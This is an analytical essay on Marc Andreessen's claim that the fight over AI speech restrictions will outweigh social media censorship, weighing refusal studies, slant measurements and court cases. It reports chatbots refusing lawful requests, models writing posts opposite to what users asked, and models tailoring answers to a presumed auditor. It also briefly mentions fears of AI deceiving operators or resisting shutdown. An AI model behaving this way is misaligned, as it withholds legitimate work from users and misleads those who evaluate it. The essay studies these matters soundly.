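# Marc Andreessen's claim that the fight over AI censorship will matter more than the fight over social media censorship

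## What Andreessen said in 2023 and 2024

In June 2023 the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that the fight over what artificial intelligence (AI) may say would matter far more than the fight over social media censorship. He made the claim in "Why AI Will Save the World", a long essay against restrictions on the technology, and repeated it in stronger terms in interviews after the US presidential election of November 2024. The social media dispute, which is older, is about what companies such as Facebook and Twitter should take down and who may pressure them to do so. The AI dispute is about chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write their own answers and which their makers train to refuse some requests.

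Andreessen co-created Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and co-founded Netscape, which sold Mosaic's successor. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz launched the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z. It had more than $40 billion under management when the Hoover Institution interviewed him after the 2024 election. In *Transcript for Marc Andreessen*, a January 2025 conversation on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says he joined the board of Facebook, now Meta, in 2007. He also invested in Twitter, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Reddit and the newsletter service Substack.

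This record gives him first-hand knowledge that few commentators have. He told Fridman that he took part in arguments over speech rules at most of these companies. He also said he was first asked to censor the internet in 1992, when he was earning $6.25 an hour on the browser project at a public university. His boss wanted a filter for nudity. Andreessen declined, partly because he didn't know how to write one and partly on principle.

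The same record shows that Andreessen has money at stake. His firm backs AI start-ups, including the coding company Replit, and rules on what AI may produce are a cost to such firms. On the day of the 2024 election, *New AI Policy Update on Safety, Censorship & Unexpected Risks* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) discussed the policies that AI start-ups need to thrive. Andreessen also gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Donald Trump, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. He and his wife were early investors in The Free Press.

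None of this makes the claim false. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen divides the people who call for AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely fear harm, and "Bootleggers", who stand to profit from the rules, a distinction that economists drew from the alcohol ban of the 1920s. He questions the motives of both groups but says their arguments still deserve an answer on the merits. It is fair to treat his own arguments the same way.

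### Moderation, trust and safety, alignment

Platforms moderate content by removing users' posts, labelling them, or demoting them, which means showing them to fewer people. "Trust and safety" is the industry's name for the teams and rules that do this. Much of their work concerns fraud, threats and child abuse material, about which there is little political argument. Andreessen objects to moderation of two other categories, hate speech and misinformation, whose boundaries are disputed. According to the conservative advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2024), he regards the name "trust and safety" as a disguise for crushing speech.

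AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend. Part of this work happens in training, where people compare a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones those people preferred. The training that teaches a model to follow instructions can also teach it to refuse requests. When a model refuses to write something, there is no deleted post, and the user may have no way of knowing what a differently trained model would have written.

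Andreessen uses "alignment" more narrowly, to mean rules on harmful output. He says "AI safety" was the term of people who feared that AI would kill everyone, and "AI alignment" is the term of a later group who worry about harms to society. Researchers do not divide the terms that way. For many of them, alignment mainly means keeping AI under human control, and Andreessen dismisses the danger of losing that control elsewhere in the essay. A reader who adopts his usage will therefore count work on whether a model obeys its operator as work on a "speech code", his term for rules on what people may say on a platform or what an AI system may say.

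### The passage of June 2023

Andreessen published the essay on 6 June 2023. It was almost 7,000 words long (Fortune, 2023) and addressed the feared risks of AI one at a time. He called the first, that AI would kill humanity, a category error, arguing that AI is code that people own and control. The next section, "AI Risk #2: Will AI ruin our society?", contains the claim about censorship.

In the text on the a16z website, Andreessen begins with the word "alignment" and asks whose values are meant when people talk about aligning AI with human values. He then says he saw a comparable dispute up close, the "trust and safety" wars over social media, in which governments and activists pressed the platforms for years to suppress a wide range of content. He writes that the same worries about hate speech and misinformation are now moving directly from social media to AI.

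Andreessen first concedes that there is "no absolutist free speech position". Every country, including the United States, outlaws some content, and nearly every society rejects child pornography and incitement to real violence. Any technology that carries or generates speech will have some restrictions.

Andreessen then makes a slippery slope argument, which holds that a modest first step leads by stages to an extreme result. Such an argument is a fallacy when nobody can show why one stage should lead to the next. Andreessen says that in this case the slope is "an inevitability", and he offers a mechanism. A company sets up a framework to restrict the worst material, such as a specific hurtful word or an obviously false report that the Pope is dead. Government agencies, pressure groups and other organisations then demand that the company use the framework against whatever they find threatening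 or merely dislike. He says some will go as far as committing felonies. According to him, the cycle can run "apparently forever", and in social media it had been getting more fervent for a decade, "with only certain exceptions".

Those exceptions are hard to reconcile with the word "inevitability". In the passage, Andreessen does not explain what made them possible or what would stop a restriction from growing. If every service must restrict something, and every restriction grows, then no service can hold a moderate position for long, including those he has invested in.

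He next applies the pattern to AI. He says supporters of alignment claim to be wise enough to design machine speech that is good for society and ban the rest, while their opponents see them as "thought police" who want to combine government, companies and universities into a dictatorship over speech, as in George Orwell's *1984*. The passage gives no example of an AI system withholding or distorting something, so his case about AI in 2023 rested on the analogy with social media.

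Andreessen says the supporters of "trust and safety" and "AI alignment" are clustered in a "very narrow slice of the global population", the American coastal elites, which include many people who work in technology or write about it. He expects many of his readers to belong to this group. He does not try to change their minds and tells them only that most people in the world do not share their ideology or want it to win.

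Andreessen then addresses readers who reject this "niche morality". He compares the fight over AI's permitted output with the earlier one over social media censorship and calls the AI fight "even more important – by a lot", because he thinks it "highly likely" that AI will become "the control layer for everything in the world". By this he means that people will reach other things through AI; in later interviews he names schools, loans, health care and government. He says that how AI is allowed to operate will matter "perhaps" more than anything ever has, and ends the section by urging readers not to let the thought police suppress AI.

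Set out as an argument, the passage runs as follows:

1. Once a framework for restricting speech exists, pressure on the people who run it makes the restrictions grow.
2. A small group with similar politics sets the restrictions, for AI as for social media.
3. AI will stand between people and nearly everything else they do.
4. Therefore the fight over what AI may say matters far more than the fight over social media censorship.

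Andreessen claims that restrictions grow and that a small group writes them, for both social media and AI. If both claims are true, the fight over AI is worth having, but it isn't necessarily the bigger fight. His "by a lot" depends on the claim that AI will be the control layer. That claim alone would show only that whoever governs AI will hold great power, which many people who want strict regulation of AI also believe. His warning about censorship also requires that the restrictions spread and that the wrong people write them.

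Andreessen also changes the subject between his conclusion, which is about what AI may "say/generate", and his reason, which is about how AI may "operate". A chatbot that will not write a joke about a politician is withholding speech, but a system that turns down a mortgage application is making a decision about someone's life, and a person can object to that without having any view on censorship. Andreessen treats the two as one issue, and much of his claim's force comes from decisions like the mortgage rejection rather than from withheld speech.

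Two paraphrases of the passage need correcting. One says the AI fight will "dwarf" the social media fight, but that word is not in the a16z text. Andreessen wrote "even more important – by a lot". The other says he blames a "narrow coastal elite", which shortens a longer phrase and changes its meaning. He was describing a narrow slice of the world's population, and the staff of any industry in any one country would fit that description. The contentious claim is that the people in this slice think alike and impose their thinking on everyone else. He makes that accusation separately, when he writes of a "small and isolated coterie of partisan social engineers".

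### From "by a lot" to "a million times"

Andreessen returned to the comparison on *The Joe Rogan Experience* (episode 2234, 26 November 2024), in the same conversation in which he described meetings with Biden officials about AI start-ups. His exact wording is uncertain because the newsletter writer Ben Averbook reported it in two ways. Averbook's caption to a clip, reproduced by the conservative site Hot Air (2024), says that AI control "will be 1000x worse" than social media censorship. *Silicon Valley's Warning*, published in Averbook's newsletter Curated Curiosity, says only that it "has the potential to be" a thousand times worse, so neither version is safe to quote as Andreessen's. Both give roughly the same multiplier and the same reason, which is again the control layer. The caption adds everyday examples about children's education, loans and front doors.

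Andreessen's December 2024 interview with Bari Weiss, the founder of The Free Press, is better documented. In it, he called "the censorship and political control of AI" a thousand times more dangerous than the same thing on social media, and then "maybe a million times more dangerous", as quoted by UnHerd (2024). MRC Free Speech America's quotation is almost identical. The Free Press included the million figure in its own summary but omitted the "maybe".

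Andreessen gives no unit of danger and no calculation, and his multiplier jumps from a thousand to a million within a sentence, so it is there for emphasis. His 2023 wording commits him to less and is easier to test, because it requires only that the fight over AI censorship matter much more than the fight over social media censorship.

Other changes between the essay and the Weiss interview matter more than the multiplier. "Important" became "dangerous", and Andreessen added "political control" to censorship, so the claim now explicitly covers the mortgage case. In the essay, restrictions expand gradually over years. By December 2024 he was saying that AI companies had watched social media companies take a decade to build a "censorship machine" and had decided to build theirs at the start. That leaves little room for gradual expansion, and the argument now depends more on the people who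 write the rules. He told Weiss that large numbers of staff set the policies and encode them in the systems, so what users experience is overwhelmingly intentional.

Earlier in 2024 Google's Gemini had produced images of historical figures with the wrong race, including a black George Washington, which gave Andreessen an example. He called it "100% intentional". Hot Air (2024) also relayed his story of complaining to a professor at one of the AI companies that chatbots deliver "patronizing moral lectures". The professor answered that his undergraduates liked the lectures and expected technology to work that way. Andreessen told the story as a sign of how far things had gone, but it could equally mean that some of the lecturing exists because some customers want it.

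Andreessen told Weiss that AI was "not in charge yet", but he warned that the danger would arrive "by default unless people fight it".

When he spoke to Fridman in January 2025, his tone had changed, and he did not say how many times more the fight over AI censorship would matter. He listed censorship as one of several "trillion-dollar questions", meaning questions whose answers will make or lose people a trillion dollars, alongside the future of chips and the choice between open and closed models. He described it partly as an export problem, because he thought not very many countries would want to run their schools, hospitals and politics on an AI trained in "the most extreme left-wing California politics". He also believed that the 2024 election had moved the United States from a path on which things would get "really bad" to one on which they would go well, so the danger he had described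 to Weiss a month earlier now depended, at least in America, on who held office. He directed his sharpest complaints at the European Union.

Rogan interviewed Andreessen again in May 2026. According to the summary Andreessen's firm posted with the interview, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), AI is moving from novelty to infrastructure, and he expects its long-run effects to be overwhelmingly positive despite public fear of automation and surveillance. This keeps his premise that AI will be a control layer but draws an optimistic conclusion from it. In the summary, he neither retracts nor repeats what he told Weiss.

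The Fridman interview also contains Andreessen's fullest account of how the slippery slope works. Once a company has rules, enforcement and penalties, he said, it owns a "ring of power", and anyone inside or outside the company can ask to have it used for one more purpose. He said this process began at the social media companies in 2012 or 2013 and ended around 2023. He credited Substack, Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and Mark Zuckerberg's changes at Facebook with ending it. Andreessen had a stake in all three companies, so he was well placed to watch it happen. But his essay had called the process inevitable, and by this account three companies stopped it after about ten years.

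## Do speech restrictions keep growing, on social media and in AI?

The best evidence for Andreessen's slippery slope, in which each restriction leads to demands for more, is the decade before those three companies changed course. Platforms publish their rules, so anyone can check whether the rules came to restrict more speech. It is harder to find out who asked for the changes, and harder still to show that the process can't stop.

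### How platform rules grew

*Scope Creep* (Mchangama, Fanlo and Alkiviadou, 2023) traced the hate speech rules of eight platforms from their founding to 2023. Three of the eight banned hate speech in 2014, and seven did by 2018. No platform banned harmful stereotypes about protected groups in 2014, but three did by 2023, and two had also banned conspiracy theories about such groups. The average list of protected characteristics grew from fewer than five before 2011 to twelve by 2020, as platforms added caste, pregnancy, veteran status and others. Only Reddit had not widened its policy since first writing one.

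YouTube's hate speech rules protected two characteristics in 2005 and fourteen by the end of 2019. YouTube removed 18,950 videos for hate speech in the last quarter of 2018 and 88,589 in the same quarter of 2019, after expanding the policy. But its definition of hate speech had narrowed in 2008, when it dropped wording from 2006 that banned slurs and stereotypes. It restored that wording in 2019.

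Mchangama and colleagues describe these changes without testing what caused them. One explanation they raise is "censorship envy", the legal scholar Eugene Volokh's term for a group seeing another win protection and asking for the same. A company that refuses then looks biased. Andreessen describes a similar mechanism, but there are other possible explanations. Twitter and Reddit wrote their hate speech rules late and may have copied long lists from elsewhere. Germany's 2017 law on removing illegal posts may also have contributed, although the rules were growing both before and after it. There is strong evidence that the rules widened, but little evidence about who widened them.

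### What the courts decided about official pressure

Litigation has revealed some of the requests. Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users sued federal officials over their contacts with platforms about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. They called these contacts jawboning, meaning informal government pressure on a private company to restrict speech. One official told the companies that "removing bad information" was an easy way to make the White House think they were acting, according to Libertarian Guide's *The Supreme Court’s Dangerous Standing Ruling in Murthy v. Missouri*. In an August 2024 letter to Congress, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that senior Biden officials had repeatedly pressed Meta to remove COVID-19 posts, including humour and satire, but that the decisions were Meta's own.

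In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that officials had played a role in at least some moderation decisions, but found that the platforms had their own incentives to moderate and often exercised their own judgement. Justice Amy Coney Barrett noted in the Court's opinion that platforms had long acted against posts they considered false, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Murthy v. Missouri* recounts. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown an injury that they could trace to particular officials and that an order against future pressure would prevent.

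The Court did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment. The three dissenters thought they had, and the Louisiana Attorney General, whose state was a plaintiff, quotes them calling the campaign "blatantly unconstitutional".

The case ended in March 2026 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. It bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the federal cybersecurity agency from coercing social media companies into removing content. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* describes the ban as permanent, but Particle News reports that it lasts ten years and protects only the accounts of the individual plaintiffs and the official accounts of the two states. Particle News also reports that agencies may still tell a platform that a post is wrong, as long as they make no threat. In May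 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had settled a second jawboning suit, *Berenson v. Biden*.

The Trump administration, which already agreed with the plaintiffs, settled both cases, so the settlements are weak evidence of what a court would have found. Both were civil suits, and neither supports Andreessen's remark about felonies. They do confirm that officials asked for more restriction. But the contacts in *Murthy* mostly concerned health and election claims in and after 2020, so they cannot explain why the lists of protected characteristics had already grown to twelve by then.

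### The reversals of 2022 and 2025

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. Within weeks the company stopped enforcing its rule against COVID-19 misinformation and restored Donald Trump's account. Other platforms loosened their rules during 2023. The digital rights group Free Press (not Bari Weiss's publication) complained that year that the largest companies had rolled back policies against hate, harassment and lies, according to MediaPost's *Report Blasts Social Platforms For Changing Course On Misinformation, Political Ads*. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and replace it with notes written by users. Meta also dropped some restrictions on posts about immigration and gender.

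These changes refute "inevitability", but they are consistent with a weaker claim that restrictions tend to grow until somebody with enough power wants them to stop. Musk paid $44 billion for that power, and Zuckerberg had it because he controls most of Meta's votes. Meta made its change two weeks before a new president took office. A different owner or a different election result could have left the old rules in place, so these changes don't show that there is a dependable limit on restrictions.

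The retreat was also partial. The platforms still ban threats and child abuse material, and Meta kept its fact-checkers outside the United States. Mchangama and colleagues found that the share of platforms banning each kind of hateful content was at least as high in 2023 as in 2018, which suggests that the platforms first loosened their handling of misinformation and their enforcement more than their written hate speech rules.

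### Whether chatbots refuse more than they did

If AI had followed the same path, chatbots would be refusing more contested requests each year. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, has tested this more than once. In the first round, in February 2024, most chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*.

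Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI Models*, repeated the exercise between 26 August and 10 September 2025. They gave eight models the same 64 prompts on lawful but disputed subjects, such as transgender athletes in women's sport and whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. Of these, 24 asked for the arguments behind a view and 40 asked for a Facebook post promoting one. An answer that contradicted the request counted as a refusal, while one that complied and added counterarguments did not. For three companies they could compare the share of prompts accepted with the 2024 figure:

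| Company | All prompts, 2024 | All prompts, 2025 | Facebook posts, 2024 | Facebook posts, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36% | 73% | 0% | 58% |
| Google | 46% | 91% | 33% | 85% |
| OpenAI | 71% | 80% | 56% | 68% |

The researchers had added prompts since 2024, and they gave each prompt to each model only once, in English. These factors could explain OpenAI's nine-point change, but they are much less likely to explain Google's rise from 46% to 91%.

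SpeechMap, a volunteer project that asks models to write contentious speech, found in April 2025 that OpenAI's models had become less permissive over time, with a partial recovery in the GPT-4.1 series, according to All Global News' *AI Chatbot Controversy Test*. By 2026 SpeechMap had collected 569,000 responses from 269 models. About 64% complied fully, 28% refused and the rest were evasive. These figures combine old and new models, so they can't show a trend, and compliance varied widely. One version of xAI's Grok 4.20 complied 98.2% of the time and another 62.6%. Anthropic's score, which gives its recent models the most weight, was 39.3.

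Anthropic's low SpeechMap score is more consistent with the Future of Free Speech's results than it seems. In that test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 supplied arguments every time and refused only requests for Facebook posts, which SpeechMap's requests more closely resemble. SpeechMap also relies on an AI judge, and its organisers found that any two judges disagree on a substantial fraction of responses. They recently switched to a judge made by xAI, one of the highest-scoring companies. The switch barely changed the overall average but lowered Anthropic's score by 3.6 points.

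In one episode, outside pressure reduced a chatbot's restrictions, contrary to Andreessen's mechanism. When xAI released Grok 4 Fast, its compliance was about 78%, down from the company's usual 90% or more. After SpeechMap published the result, xAI changed the model's standing instructions and asked for a retest, in which its two versions scored 94.1% and 97.9%. A chatbot company has a commercial reason to give way to such pressure, because each refusal disappoints the customer who made the request, whereas a platform that deletes a post disappoints its author but may please advertisers.

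Counting refusals can miss less obvious restrictions. In *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, Greene and Shapiro (2025) turned news headlines into opinion questions on 19 issues and asked models to argue each side. No model refused outright. But when asked for a social media post answering "no", the GPT and DeepSeek models wrote one answering "yes" 22% of the time. When asked for a "yes" post, GPT wrote a "no" post 11% of the time and DeepSeek 13%. A user who only skims the post may publish the opposite of what he meant.

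Restrictions can also spread without anyone demanding them. In 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, asked ten AI models for protest flyers and poems against governments and leaders. Its paper, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, reports that the models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34% of requests about countries with restrictive ones. The researchers sent the requests from an Australian internet address, so the restrictive countries' laws did not apply to them. Google's Gemini 3 Pro still cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it declined to write a flyer against the king. The Board could not tell whether developers had chosen this behaviour or the models had absorbed it from their training data. It ran the test only once, so the results can't show whether such refusals are becoming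 more common.

Refusals on contested topics therefore fell at Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and late 2025. The evidence on OpenAI conflicts, and by 2026 the companies differed widely rather than all becoming more restrictive. The Future of Free Speech's comparison starts eight months after Andreessen's essay, so it doesn't show how the models behaved when he wrote it. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues present a system that tracks refusals on more than 400 social issues, which they built because companies change their policies often and explain little.

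The companies' written rules have improved less than their models' behaviour. Of the eight companies that Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues examined, seven had rules against hateful content, and only Mistral AI said precisely which groups its rule protected. Google just told users not to engage in hatred or hate speech. A vague rule lets a company make its models more restrictive again without changing the rule's wording. Most AI companies had broad rules almost from the start, whereas social media companies broadened theirs over many years. This fits Andreessen's later account, in which AI companies skipped the gradual stage, better than the one in his essay.

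### A narrow ban to watch

On 2 December 2026, the European Union began to apply a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes ("AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying", European Commission, December 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In Andreessen's account, the slippery slope starts with rules like this one, which target something that almost everyone rejects.

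Lawmakers who have banned fake nudes of politicians could plausibly go on to ban other fake images of them, some of which would be satire. South Korea already forbids deepfakes in election campaigning for a period before polling day. The Future of Free Speech's *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025) says this rule chills political speech. Companies could also overcomply by refusing lawful nudity in art or medicine.

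But a statute is harder to expand than a company's policy. Widening the EU's nudification ban would take a new amendment or a broad reading by regulators and courts, and both would happen in public. The law that introduced the ban also loosened other parts of the AI Act by postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The Future of Free Speech worries more about the EU's broad duties to reduce "systemic risk", which could lead companies to restrict lawful political content to avoid penalties. If speech restrictions do keep growing in Europe, they are more likely to grow from those duties than from the nudification ban.

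### Whose speech is it?

The refusal figures can't show whether AI refusals are comparable to social media censorship, and that comparison is a weak point in Andreessen's argument. Facebook removes something another person wrote when it deletes a post, whereas Anthropic shapes its own product when it trains Claude to decline a request, and the user can still write the text himself or ask a different model. On this view, a refusal looks more like a newspaper declining to print an article than like censorship. This is less reassuring if a few models write much of what people read, but that concern would apply even if the restrictions never grew.

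The First Amendment restrains the government, so Americans have no constitutional complaint against the rules a private company sets for its chatbot. The legal question is whether the government may dictate what the chatbot produces. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026), who works at the think tank TechFreedom, argues that it may not, because AI output is speech. He relies mainly on the user's right to receive ideas, which the Supreme Court protected in 1965 when it struck down a law that made people confirm to the post office that they wanted foreign political propaganda. He adds that developers choose the training data and decide what a model will answer, which resembles the editorial control that the Court has protected for newspapers, parades and social media. He also argues that calling a model a "product" doesn't change this, since books are products too.

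Opponents doubt that AI output is anyone's speech. The law professor Peter Salib argued in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that developers neither choose nor foresee the specific sentences a model writes, so those sentences are not the developers' speech. *AI & Freedom of Speech* raises a related doubt, that earlier legal arguments for protection did not fully account for systems whose conversation people can't tell from a human's. The editorial comparison seems weaker for a single reply that no employee has read than for a general policy on what a model will discuss. Barthold's argument from the user's rights avoids this difficulty, because a reader can have a right to read something regardless of who wrote it.

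Courts have barely begun to choose between these views. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her son killed himself following conversations with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. The judge refused, writing that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". Barthold calls this a "curious line" that defies law and logic. The case later settled, and a trial judge's early ruling does not bind other courts.

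If AI output is protected speech, officials can't order companies to widen their refusals, which removes one reason restrictions keep growing. Officials could still pressure companies informally, a practice known as jawboning. FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* describes how Missouri's attorney general threatened to investigate OpenAI over ChatGPT's ranking of presidents on antisemitism, even though Missouri had itself sued over federal jawboning. The same protection would also cover the speech codes that Andreessen objects to, so the government couldn't order companies to remove refusals either. Anyone who wants this protection and also wants an end to "niche morality" in chatbots would have to rely on competition to end it.

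### What "alignment" meant before 2023

People who feared dangerous AI were using the word "aligned" more than eight years before Andreessen wrote, in the essay on the a16z website, that the terminology "recently changed" from "AI safety" to "AI alignment". He mocks these people for fearing killer AI and attributes the word to a different group. In 2014 Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit that studied the dangers of AI smarter than people, wrote a research agenda called *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, in which they called such a system aligned if it reliably pursued beneficial goals. By early 2015 Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, was calling for machines "provably aligned with human values".

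He was right that the term's meaning had spread. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, described an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless. A company that trains a chatbot to be harmless will usually also train it to avoid offensive text. But the venture capital firm Point Nine still used the older sense in *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, its reply to the essay.

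The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* (2023) that Andreessen never engages with the fear of losing control of AI and conflates the people who hold it with the "trust and safety" camp. This is slightly unfair, since Andreessen gives the two groups separate sections and says that the first resents the second. But his use of "alignment" does blur the two concerns, which can be entirely separate. Someone who fears that an AI system will deceive its operators or resist being switched off may not mind it writing rude jokes about any politician.

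Patel's distinction also limits what we can conclude from the refusal figures. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues deliberately left out prompts that were illegal or posed existential risks. Companies could therefore have tightened limits on help with biological weapons during the same eighteen months in which they relaxed limits on political argument. Both changes would belong to the same slope only under Andreessen's definition.

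## Who decides what AI systems may say

The second step in Andreessen's argument is that a small group of people with similar politics writes the restrictions. According to UnHerd, he told Bari Weiss that the AI companies "were born woke" and that most of their employees agree with "that side of things". In his account, these employees deliberately write their politics into the models. He could be right about the staff's politics but wrong that they chose to give the models a slant, meaning answers that measurably lean towards one political side.

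### The coastal elite and the Gemini images

His description of the staff is plausible, since employees of the large American technology companies have for years given most of their political donations to Democrats. But Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who annotated the 2023 essay, objects that the people who want speech codes are not the people who worry about AI. Dwarkesh Patel made a similar objection. Jacobs gives the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could kill everyone, who Jacobs says "ain't exactly woke".

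Andreessen also told Weiss about the political theory behind his complaint, an "iron law of oligarchy" he had taken from the writer James Burnham. It holds that a small minority always ends up in charge because small elites can organise and large majorities cannot. In the interview, published by The Free Press, he called every society in history an oligarchy, including the United States, and agreed that he had switched from an old elite to a new one. If he is right, a few people will always write the rules for AI, so his objection must be to the particular people who write them now.

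His main example of their work is Google's Gemini and its historically inaccurate images of early 2024. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) explains that Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. That suited requests such as a picture of someone walking a dog, but Google had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had "shown bias" and that "we got it wrong", according to Michigan Public (2024).

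Google's explanation that the images were a mistake is more convincing than the claim that they were "100% intentional", even though Google had an obvious interest in saying so. The company chose to show more variety, but it's hard to see what anyone there would have gained from a black George Washington. Andreessen could fairly reply that people with different politics would have tested the tool on the Founding Fathers before its release. The images would then be evidence of a blind spot shared by a like-minded staff, which is a real problem but a different one from deliberate distortion.

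### How slant gets into a model

The Oversight Board lists the stages at which a company shapes what its model produces. Slant can enter at any of them.

The first influence on what an AI system says is its training text. A developer trains a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of writing, so if most of the writing on a subject leans one way, the model's answers probably will too. Developers decide which sources to include and which to filter out, but nobody reads more than a tiny part of the collection. When researchers at American universities asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it answered that China is not generally considered one. When they asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on how you define democracy. According to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), the researchers connected such differences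 to government influence over the text available in each language, but found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots.

Developers also use human ratings to train AI systems. Raters who share a political outlook may find answers that match it more helpful, even when their instructions don't mention politics. The company has some control because it picks the raters and writes their instructions, but the system can still end up with a political slant that the company didn't ask for.

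Companies control the remaining stages more deliberately. They write rules on how a model should handle contested subjects and train the model to follow them. They also place hidden instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of each conversation. Staff can rewrite these in minutes without retraining the model. Finally, separate programs called output filters can block a request or an answer. A vague rule or a crude filter can still have effects that its author didn't foresee.

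A study of Japan's 2026 general election suggests that the voting advice AI models give can stray far from what anyone planned. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked five models from three companies for voting advice on behalf of 36,300 invented voters. For voters with left-leaning views, all five models converged on the Japanese Communist Party. Staff at three companies are unlikely to have each decided to promote it.

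### What the measurements show

Many early studies of slant gave models multiple-choice political quizzes designed to place a person on a left-right scale. The results are weak evidence. Rozado points out in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* that the quizzes have their own calibration biases and force a model to choose from fixed answers, which few users do. Models also adapt their answers to whoever seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that this affects the standard tests, so a left-wing score may partly reflect answers tailored to what a researcher would likely want to hear.

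The best alternative is to show ordinary answers to ordinary people. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models, then asked 10,007 Americans to compare the answers, which produced 180,126 judgements. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning significantly left. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, respondents judged nearly all the models' answers to be left-leaning. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and those of Elon Musk's xAI had the second strongest. Respondents rated Google's and DeepSeek's models as close to neutral on average.

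The study measured perceived slant, which isn't the same as error. Most of the topics, such as whether to keep the death penalty, are questions of values with no correct answer. The raters were also all American, and an answer in favour of abolishing the death penalty would look less left-wing in Europe. The study therefore supports Andreessen's complaint about American politics but can't test his claim that most people in the world reject the values in these systems.

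When the researchers repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025, respondents rated xAI's Grok the most left-leaning. Every major model except Gemini leaned noticeably left. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers they saw as unslanted higher in quality. Hall (2025) reports these results in *AI's Political Architecture* and discloses that he is a paid adviser on unrelated matters to Meta and to a16z crypto, which is part of Andreessen's firm.

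Newer models gave similar results in June 2026. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), a Washington Post investigation, used questions modelled on the same research and checked whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments 70% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok and Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab, also leaned left more often than right. The Post limited answers to 30 words, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*. That limit leaves little room for a second side and may exaggerate how one-sided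 longer answers are, although Gemini usually gave both sides within it.

The companies' own tests are more flattering. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses, most of which had nothing to do with politics, showed signs of political bias. A month later Anthropic published a test built on paired requests, which ask a model to help first one side and then the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96% and GPT-5 89%. Shortly before, Americans had rated Grok the most left-leaning model. Both results could be right, since a model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still lean left when asked an open question. Hall also objects that the two companies used their own models as judges, and he has found that AI ratings of slant frequently differ from people's.

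Andreessen is therefore right that most leading models lean left by American standards. But the results for Grok and Arya are strong evidence against his explanation. Musk and Gab's owners despise "woke" AI and had strong reasons to remove the slant, yet their models leaned left too. The training text is a more likely cause, because all these companies train their models on much of the same public writing.

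That doesn't excuse the companies. Westwood and colleagues found that telling a model to take a neutral stance made people see its answers as more neutral, and Google has kept its models near the middle since the Gemini embarrassment. A company that knows its model leans left and could easily reduce the lean is choosing to keep it.

### Whose rulers the models protect

The Oversight Board's 2026 study found far more refusals to criticise restrictive governments than permissive ones. The researchers asked each model five times for a protest flyer against each of several named leaders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five against both Donald Trump and King Charles III. It refused all five against each of Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the king of Thailand, and in some of these refusals it cited a policy against targeting any political leader. The study's finding doesn't fit the idea that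 the politics of American coastal elites explain what models refuse, because refusals should then mostly protect causes that those elites care about.

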